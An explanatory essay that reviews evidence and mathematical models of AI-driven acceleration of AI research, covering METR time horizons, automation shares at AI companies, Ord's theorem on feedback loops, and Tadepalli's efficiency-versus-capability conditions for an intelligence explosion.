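Time horizons measure AI ability without requiring an estimate of computation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then gives the same tasks to an AI. METR fits a curve to the AI's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reads an 80 per cent horizon off the same curve, and this horizon is always much shorter.

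The length of tasks AI models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Annual growth has therefore risen from 3.3-fold to eightfold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. About two years later, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That is about eight doublings, or roughly one every three months.

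The individual figures are uncertain. In January 2026, the error bars typically spanned a factor of about two in each direction (METR, 2026). They were wider for the newest models, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for them. METR had just increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but Mythos Preview was already near the upper end of what those tasks could measure. The horizon also varies by subject. It was similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

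### AI's share of AI research

Since 2025, AI has taken over much of the work at the companies that develop it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025.

Code is only part of research, and Anthropic has since tried to measure the rest. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and placed each kind of work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

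Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The figure depends on how Anthropic's own models rated the work and on what employees happened to write down. It measures the share of work, which may differ from the share of progress if people keep making the most important decisions.

OpenAI measured how often AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) did what its researchers asked. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each session and estimated how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 across tasks of different lengths, but more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The results cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, which probably leaves out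 much of the vaguer work. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents did.

The volume of work is easier to measure. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, whereas before June it had used less agent time than human time. Each researcher also ran more experiments, though the company had more chips available.

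AI systems have had mixed results on tests of research quality. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's research, that experienced people could solve in hours or days. Success on benchmarks also does not always carry over to practice. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues in which many programming solutions passed a benchmark's automatic tests but would not have been good enough to merge into the actual project.

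### From faster work to faster progress

Estimates of how much AI helps its developers vary widely. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is of the same quality and no wordier than before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

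Even if the employees were right, the company's progress could speed up much less than their own work. Suppose 55 per cent of the time needed for an advance is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and 45 per cent on waiting for experiments and other things AI does not speed up. By Amdahl's law, the pace of progress would only about double. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers' work five times as fast would be enough.

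METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with access to internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main finding that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

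Both numbers come with serious reservations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, and performance on these may be improving faster than on other tasks. Outsiders also cannot examine the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

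### Two changes of pace

Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". That is a fair description of the growth in training computation since 2012, but measures of capability suggest that the pace has changed at least once.

The better-documented change came in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April, and that METR's time horizons began growing about 40 per cent faster in October. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time, as companies worked more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A later Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get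 only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

This looks like the one-time change in the example of the 27-fold company, with reinforcement learning as the added factor.

METR's result would be a second change, since it compares the past year with a period that mostly followed the first change. It is also the first with direct evidence that AI's own contribution was the main cause. But the result is based on a single company and about a year of data. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could also be consistent with Mythos being a single step up and the rate of progress otherwise staying the same. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos might have improved because of an unusually large increase in training computation. METR's access to internal data makes that a less likely explanation for the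 whole year, but the redactions prevent others from checking.

The evidence therefore favours fast, roughly exponential growth, with the growth rate rising in 2024 and probably again since late 2025. It does not yet show doubling times that keep getting shorter, although two increases in two years might also be the start of that pattern. It would take a few more years of growth at a constant rate to tell the two apart.

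### Which gains share a cause

Spending on chips is the most important common cause of gains in AI efficiency, speed and capability. Chips are used to train larger models, test new algorithms and generate text for other models to learn from. Having more of them also makes methods that depend on scale more valuable. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026 for security reasons, Astra's share of chips fell by 59 per cent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips. A chip shortage would affect all these activities at once, while restricting one of them mostly moves the chips to other work.

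Smaller models are another shared cause of these gains, as in Forethought's example of a model made three times smaller. Better data is a partly separate cause, since companies pay specialists to write examples and build practice tasks, which does not always require larger training runs. This may be why ability kept rising while training computation grew little.

More recently, feedback has become another of these causes. For most of the period since 2012, people wrote nearly all the code and designed the experiments, and investors paid for more chips because earlier models had done well. That loop depended on sales and investment, and each round took years. AI that helps with research can shorten each round. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September,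 and in September or October 2026. If each model helped develop the next, a generation took a month or two. However, developers can also produce models this often by training an existing one further, and it is unclear how much any of the three contributed to its successor.

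## Faster machines that speed up their own improvement

If each AI system helps to build the next one sooner, the time between generations keeps shrinking. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. AI systems that are just as good at the job then take over, and they run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes them one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into

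2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After 2, 3 and 3.5 years, the machines are 2, 4 and 8 times as fast as at the start. At 4 years their speed would be infinite.

Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion". The two-year version comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, but the argument goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which used different numbers.

### Solomonoff's equations

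Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halves every four years when only people work on it, and every two years once AI has doubled the number of researchers. In the equations, c is the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, relative to the human number at the start. The amount of computing a dollar buys is x, and R is annual spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists together. Then

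dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 c.

Cheaper computing makes the research community grow faster, and a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. With R at 1, the community becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. This takes 11.1 years with R at 0.1 and 21.5 years with R at 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes it take less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not believe the community would become infinite, and noted that such results usually mean the equations no longer hold. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

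The two-year series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Chip research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of density, or roughly 15 per cent per doubling. If that continued, the intervals would be 2, 1.15 and 0.66 years, and the series would end after 4.7 years instead of four. If each doubling of density also made the AI engineers only 1.4 times as fast, as Pollack's rule suggests, the series would end after about 11 years. Serial speed has risen even more slowly since Dennard scaling ended, so the AI engineers would have to be programs that can use many processors at once.

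Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* has a version in which the engineers are software copies of people and the first doubling takes 18 months. Giving them chips from six doublings in the future would make progress 64 times as fast, whereas Yudkowsky expected that giving such chips to Intel's human engineers would make little difference. A problem that would hold up human engineers for ten years would take the copies about eight weeks. This requires their laboratory equipment to become 64 times as fast too, which Yudkowsky assumed for the example but did not consider realistic.

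### How small the gains can be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how strong the feedback has to be to produce a singularity. In his first model, each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, because separate inventions, such as a better sorting algorithm and a more efficient circuit, multiply each other's effects. Computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, so both knowledge and speed become infinite in finite time.

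Moravec considered this too optimistic, since new inventions often replace old ones. But he found that knowledge would still become infinite in a finite time with much weaker returns, where computing power grows with the square of knowledge. That could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. If total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

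Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then examined the equation

dx/dt = x^q,

where x starts at 1. If q is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If q is 2, x becomes infinite at time 1. Lowering q to 1.1 postpones this to time 10, and lowering it to 1.01 postpones it to time 100, but any value above 1 leads to infinity eventually.

The same is true of the intervals between generations. Suppose the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as fast, and so on. If the first interval is two years, the next three are 1, 2/3 and 1/2 years. The total grows without limit, although a million generations take only about 29 years. If the tenth generation is instead 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times, the intervals are 2, 1/2, 2/9 and 1/8 years and so on, and the total for infinitely many generations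 is 3.3 years. By the hundredth generation, each machine is only about 2 per cent faster than the one before.

### Why the equations run to infinity

Ord argues that treating feedback as continuous makes infinity look easier to reach than it is. Recent models of AI research mostly use the equation Moravec studied, with ability A in place of x:

dA/dt = k A^q.

With k = 1 and q = 2, ability takes half a year to double from 1 to 2, a quarter of a year to double from 2 to 4, and an eighth of a year to double from 4 to 8. If the doublings continue forever, their times add up to one year. For any q above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Growth in this family of equations is therefore either at most exponential or reaches infinity in a finite time.

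Ability can also grow faster than exponentially while remaining finite at every date. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. But such intermediate growth requires the strength of the feedback to fall within a narrow range.

A continuous equation assumes that each improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the resulting howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the howl well, but in AI a step can take months or years.

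Starting from A = 1, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year. If ability instead rises by A² in a single step each year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. This stepwise version still grows far faster than any exponential, but it can never become infinite, because only a finite number of steps occur before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

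### Ord's theorem

Ord's theorem covers feedback loops whose rounds can vary in length. If round n takes time Tₙ and raises ability by ΔAₙ, ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite.

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. If the second fails, ability stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are.

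Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every date, however much each round multiplies it. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and ability becomes infinite even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. But that would take about 100 years, so growth that reaches infinity can still be slow.

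Forecasters therefore need to know how long each round of improvement takes (the generation time) as well as how long ability takes to double. In the series 1, 2, 6, 42, doubling times shrink towards zero, but a singularity cannot happen because every generation still takes a year. Someone who looked only at the doubling times might wrongly expect one.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for a continuous equation in which each improvement helps research only after a fixed delay. With this delay, ability stays finite no matter how high the returns to research are. The proof assumes that the delay applies to all of AI's research work, so it does not cover cases where some improvements help immediately.

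### A minimum of six months

Suppose no generation can take less than six months. The intervals in the original example become 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 years and so on. From the third generation onwards, speed doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year.

| Years since the start | No feedback | Feedback, six-month minimum | Feedback, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
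| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | infinite |
| 6 | 8 | 256 | – |
| 10 | 32 | 65,536 | – |

The minimum makes no difference for the first three and a half years. Data from that period would fit both curves equally well, so distinguishing them would require knowing what takes up the time in each generation.

The growth rate also depends heavily on the minimum time per generation. If speed doubles each generation, a minimum of one year leads to twofold annual growth, three months to 16-fold and one month to about 4,000-fold.

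If each generation added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, growth would be linear once generations could not get any shorter. Ord considers a fixed percentage gain plausible. He expects growth in an intelligence explosion to start as exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as automation shortens the generations. It would settle into a much faster exponential when they cannot get any shorter, and level off as improvements run out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the delay becomes the limit as research speeds up, but adds that difficulties in dividing and coordinating the work could limit progress sooner.

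### What takes the time

Ord roughly estimates that the loops that improve AI take anywhere from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the program controlling its own use of tools, to decades, for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits on today's chips. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI could rewrite that program thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

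| Step | Time it takes | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the program around a model | Seconds | Almost all of it |
| Setting up and running an experiment | Days to months | Coding and analysis, more than computation |
| Training a leading model | About 3 months in 2025 | The computation needed |
| Designing a chip | Months to years | Much of the design and checking |
| Manufacturing a chip | About 3 months | Very little |
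| Building a chip factory | 3 to 4 years | Planning, more than construction |
| Replacing today's lithography | Decades | Research, more than trials of equipment |

The training time comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which put the gap between leading models at one to two years. Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models had lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, with runs at about nine months, because a company that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. By the same reasoning, faster progress in chips and algorithms would favour shorter runs.

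A developer that halves the computation needed for training can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided the work can still be spread over as many chips. Forethought estimates that, if models did not need retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which goes entirely into making training faster, so acceleration is only about 20 per cent slower. In a more extreme scenario, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

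Retraining causes a more serious delay if automation arrives before training runs have become shorter. In one of Forethought's simulations, software becomes infinitely efficient five months after AI takes over the research if no retraining is needed. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days and ten months if it lasts 30 days. Both simulations allow training times to fall towards zero, which Ord considers very unlikely, so they are a better guide to the start of an acceleration than to its end.

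Shorter training runs would not remove the need for experiments. Before a final training run, companies test ideas at various scales, generate data and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). AI can already do much of the human work involved. *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks OpenAI's models, quotes an August 2026 press report that the company's Astra could turn an idea into code, run the experiment and return the results, or do work from a paper that used to take a researcher a week. But if an experiment occupies a thousand chips for a month, faster programming doesn't shorten it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future of full self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace.

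Solomonoff's loop also depends on chip factories. If AI cut design time to almost nothing but each new chip still took three months to manufacture, there could be at most four generations a year. If each generation doubled speed, growth could not exceed 16-fold a year. Engineers cannot keep doubling the speed of chips for long without new manufacturing processes, which often need new factories. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

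Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled every two years even though factories take longer than that to build, because chipmakers start on the next generation before finishing the current one. This overlap makes new products more frequent, but it doesn't make them feed back into the design of later ones any faster. Engineers who planned a factory in 2021 could not use the chips it first produced in 2024. Similarly, the three Anthropic models that finished training a month or two apart in 2026 may each have come too late to help much with the next.

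### Fast growth without infinity

None of this rules out a fast takeoff. Ord gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern lasted a year, ability would rise about 310-fold, compared with threefold at a steady 10 per cent a month. If it continued, ability would eventually outgrow any exponential, though it would never become infinite.

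Even if automation made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the previous pace. Whether a takeoff is fast in the ordinary sense depends on how far the generation time falls and how much each generation gains. Ord's theorem doesn't limit either.

The theorem makes an explosion harder to recognise from its early stages. With the standard equation, a few years of data on the returns to research are enough to predict whether growth runs to infinity. Under the theorem, the outcome depends on the whole future course of the gains and generation times, so weak returns now could be followed by strong ones later, or the reverse. Ord still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion, but suggests that leading companies should also have to report their generation times. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said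 that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the word "probably".

### More labour or more intelligence

The AI engineers become faster in the two-year example and more numerous in Solomonoff's equations, without becoming more intelligent in either case. Ord regards such explosions of efficiency or labour as something of a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

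How much a labour explosion would achieve depends on whether more work of the same kind is enough. Yudkowsky notes that a chimpanzee could not do in 100 years what a human does in 95. Current AI systems have a similar difficulty with tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Much of their recent progress came from training on problems with checkable answers, and Ord doubts that even unlimited computation would make today's methods succeed at the rest.

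Speed and intelligence could also explode together. Chalmers imagines machines that, after every two years of their own thinking time, produce successors twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Each generation would take half as much calendar time as the last, so both speed and intelligence would grow without limit within four years. Solomonoff suggested that larger machines might be more capable as well as more productive, because the parts of one machine could share everything they know, while two scientists can share only what they can put into words. A machine's scientific output might therefore more than double when its size doubles.

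Intelligence is much harder to put into an equation than speed, because it has no natural unit. The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with Elo ratings and odds of winning in chess. But a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit on a logarithmic scale.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 10,000, and then none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 10,000 to infinity, but its success rate only rises from 99 per cent to 100. Ord thinks METR's time horizons behave in much the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon would reliably complete tasks of any length that are like those in the test, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

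## A model in which efficiency and capability must both improve

Most recent models of a software intelligence explosion combine all improvements in AI software into a single number. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built one such model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Houlden extended it later that year. Both models start when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. In both, the number is the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and its growth accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above one.

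### Published estimates of r

Since people have done nearly all AI research so far, the estimates compare past human research with past gains in software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used the equation

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is software efficiency, I is the research under way at a given time and θ is a constant. A large β means that ideas quickly get harder to find, and λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

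The language model estimate in the table comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The others come from Erdil and colleagues.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Measure of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Tests of changes to the program |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Authors of papers |
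| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | Authors of papers |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Number of papers |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | Authors of papers |

Chess has the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. The estimate of r still depends on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and the number of tests grew 23 per cent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Dividing the rates works only if both have settled into steady growth. Fitting the full equation to the data gives an r of 0.825.

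The chess estimate also depends on how ratings translate into efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used a formula in which doubling the computation adds about 99 rating points. At 60 points per doubling, in line with the usual rule of thumb, the same rise in rating would imply 1.65 times as many doublings of efficiency, and r would be about 1.4.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of the other fields. For SAT solvers, they assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, because the time leap experiment had found that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. That experiment counted solved problems and did not measure a doubling time.

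Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to computer vision among these fields. They raised the computer vision estimate of r to between 1 and 4 because it leaves out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and AI researchers in their scenario would not.

Davidson and Houlden also began with an r of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 to account for new capabilities, and raised it to 4 to account for gains after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because computation for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger machines, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by the time AI took over. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Each adjustment is reasonable,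 but several are guesses, and together they are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of one. Davidson and Houlden put r at about 1 to 2 when they count only improvements in the efficiency of running models.

### How large the explosion would be

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI replaces each researcher with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast. They assumed this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Software could then improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and r would fall steadily as it improved.

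Davidson and Houlden concluded that AI would probably (about 60 per cent) make more than three years of progress in under a year, but was unlikely (about 20 per cent) to make more than ten. A "year of progress" means a recent year's gains from software and extra computation combined. They attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

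Most of this comes from the initial jump in speed. With the median values, the first software doubling after automation takes about 11 days, compared with three months before, and the next is only about 3 per cent quicker. Even with no further acceleration, an eightfold jump would fit four years of overall progress into one.

If the pace of progress did not change after the initial jump, fitting three years of progress into one would require a sixfold jump, and fitting in ten would require a twentyfold jump. Under the range Davidson and Houlden assumed, the chances of jumps at least this large are about 60 and 17 per cent, almost the same as their results. Simulations in which progress later speeds up roughly balance those in which it slows down. The headline results therefore depend heavily on the assumed size of the jump, which Davidson and Houlden based on small surveys of researchers,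 rough calculations and their own judgement.

### When more researchers are not enough

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli objects to measuring research with a single number, because doing so implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In a single-number model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much more capable one.

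Eth and Davidson include capability, but they convert it into an equivalent number of copies, which assumes that more copies could make up for a missing ability. Ho and Whitfill illustrate a similar problem with GPT-2. Even an unlimited number of copies of it would arguably change very little.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all necessary. Capability, α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is AI's output on those tasks per unit of computation. The amount of AI labour, X, is measured in human-researcher equivalents and equals efficiency times the stock of computation for running AI, which is fixed. The number of people, L, is also fixed.

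Within a task that AI can do, people and AI can replace each other. The tasks themselves are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below one. When people and AI divide the tasks in the best way, and σ is 0.5, total research is

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L).

The formula applies while AI labour is plentiful enough for people to do only the tasks that AI cannot. If AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread too thinly across them, people do some of those tasks too, and total research is L + X.

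For example, a company with 100 human researchers would do as much research as the following numbers of researchers working without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 1,000 people | Worth 10,000 | Worth 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 5,525 | 9,920 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 10,100 | 505,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, making it a thousand times as efficient raises research only from 364 to 400. The 100 people can concentrate on the other half, but the amount they can do still limits the total.

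Improving capability alone also fails, because the amount of AI labour stays fixed. If that labour is equivalent to 1,000 people, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50 to 90 per cent triples research. Raising it further to 99 per cent adds almost nothing, because the same computation has to cover more tasks. Even AI that could do every task would supply only the work of 1,000 people. Efficiency gains increase the supply of AI labour, much as population growth increases the number of human researchers.

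### The two conditions

To find out whether progress accelerates, Tadepalli links both kinds of improvement to a single level of technology, A:

1. Efficiency grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ).
2. The amount of AI labour therefore grows as A^η. The limit set by human-only tasks, which is L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research grows at the slower of these two rates.
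3. Technology grows at a rate proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), as in the chess study. For this rate to keep rising, research must grow quickly enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

An explosion therefore requires both

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1 and capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1.

For each doubling of cumulative research, efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. If either return is below one, a high value of the other cannot compensate.

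Nobody can observe A directly, but if technology and research have both grown at steady rates, researchers can estimate each condition as a ratio of growth rates.

### The baseline calculation

Tadepalli uses continuous growth rates, in which 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
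| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency figure means that AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of computation each year. It is an average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The rest is divided equally among three estimates of training efficiency, even though training efficiency is not what the model requires. The staff figure, about 2.4-fold a year, comes from leading AI companies since late 2022. Efficiency returns are therefore

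0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Capability growth takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. The horizon has recently doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year, but some of that growth came from larger training runs. Because the model holds computation fixed, Tadepalli counts only the 46 per cent of the growth attributed to better software.

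The index k describes how much work consists of long tasks. With k at 1.31, doubling the time horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that it previously could not. Tadepalli estimated k from the METR tasks that have measured human completion times.

No one has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI. The attempt by Whitfill and Wu to measure how readily computation can replace researchers concerned training and experiments, so it offers only indirect evidence. With these inputs, capability returns are

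1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 before rounding. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. Actual research would rise much less than that, since it also needs enough AI labour.

Capability returns are comfortably above the threshold of one, but efficiency returns are only just above it. If σ were zero and everything else were unchanged, capability returns would still be about 1.35. Efficiency returns would fall below one if efficiency grew just 7 per cent more slowly than assumed.

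### What the 49 per cent means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of simulations.

Efficiency returns were above one in 56 per cent of cases and capability returns in 85 per cent, so using either condition alone would overstate the chance of an explosion compared with the full model. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

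The 49 per cent figure is the share of simulations in which the conditions held, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges and weights that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. It also assumes that the model's equations are correct and leaves out obstacles such as a shortage of computation for experiments.

One of the four efficiency estimates covers only gains that do not depend on scale. Those gains amounted to 2.6-fold over 11 years, far below the other three estimates. Leaving this estimate out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

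How research is measured matters even more. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year. If the leading companies' progress depends on that wider effort, efficiency returns would be above 4, well outside the range in the simulations. Ho and Whitfill point out that AI companies use outside ideas, including a method from computer vision that is now common in language models. Counting the computation used in experiments as part of research would instead lower efficiency returns to 0.8.

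The estimates of both returns also come from dividing growth rates, a shortcut that gave nearly three times the fitted value for chess. Here, the estimates could be too high or too low. For example, if AI companies began hiring faster only recently, software progress may not yet have caught up, and the ratio would be too low. An error much smaller than the one for chess could move the estimate of efficiency returns across the threshold.

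Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for the feedback to sustain an acceleration, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, though it has been growing. This is consistent with Tadepalli's baseline, whose conditions describe the long run, as technology keeps advancing. Feedback that is too weak now could become strong enough once AI can do more of the work.

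### From longer tasks to more automated research

The capability estimate uses task length as its only measure of difficulty. But some short tasks may be harder to automate than long ones. Deciding which experiment to run might take an experienced researcher ten minutes, while cleaning up a large body of code takes a week. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research. If judgement and planning remain difficult for AI, the time horizon could keep growing while the automated share of research hardly changes.

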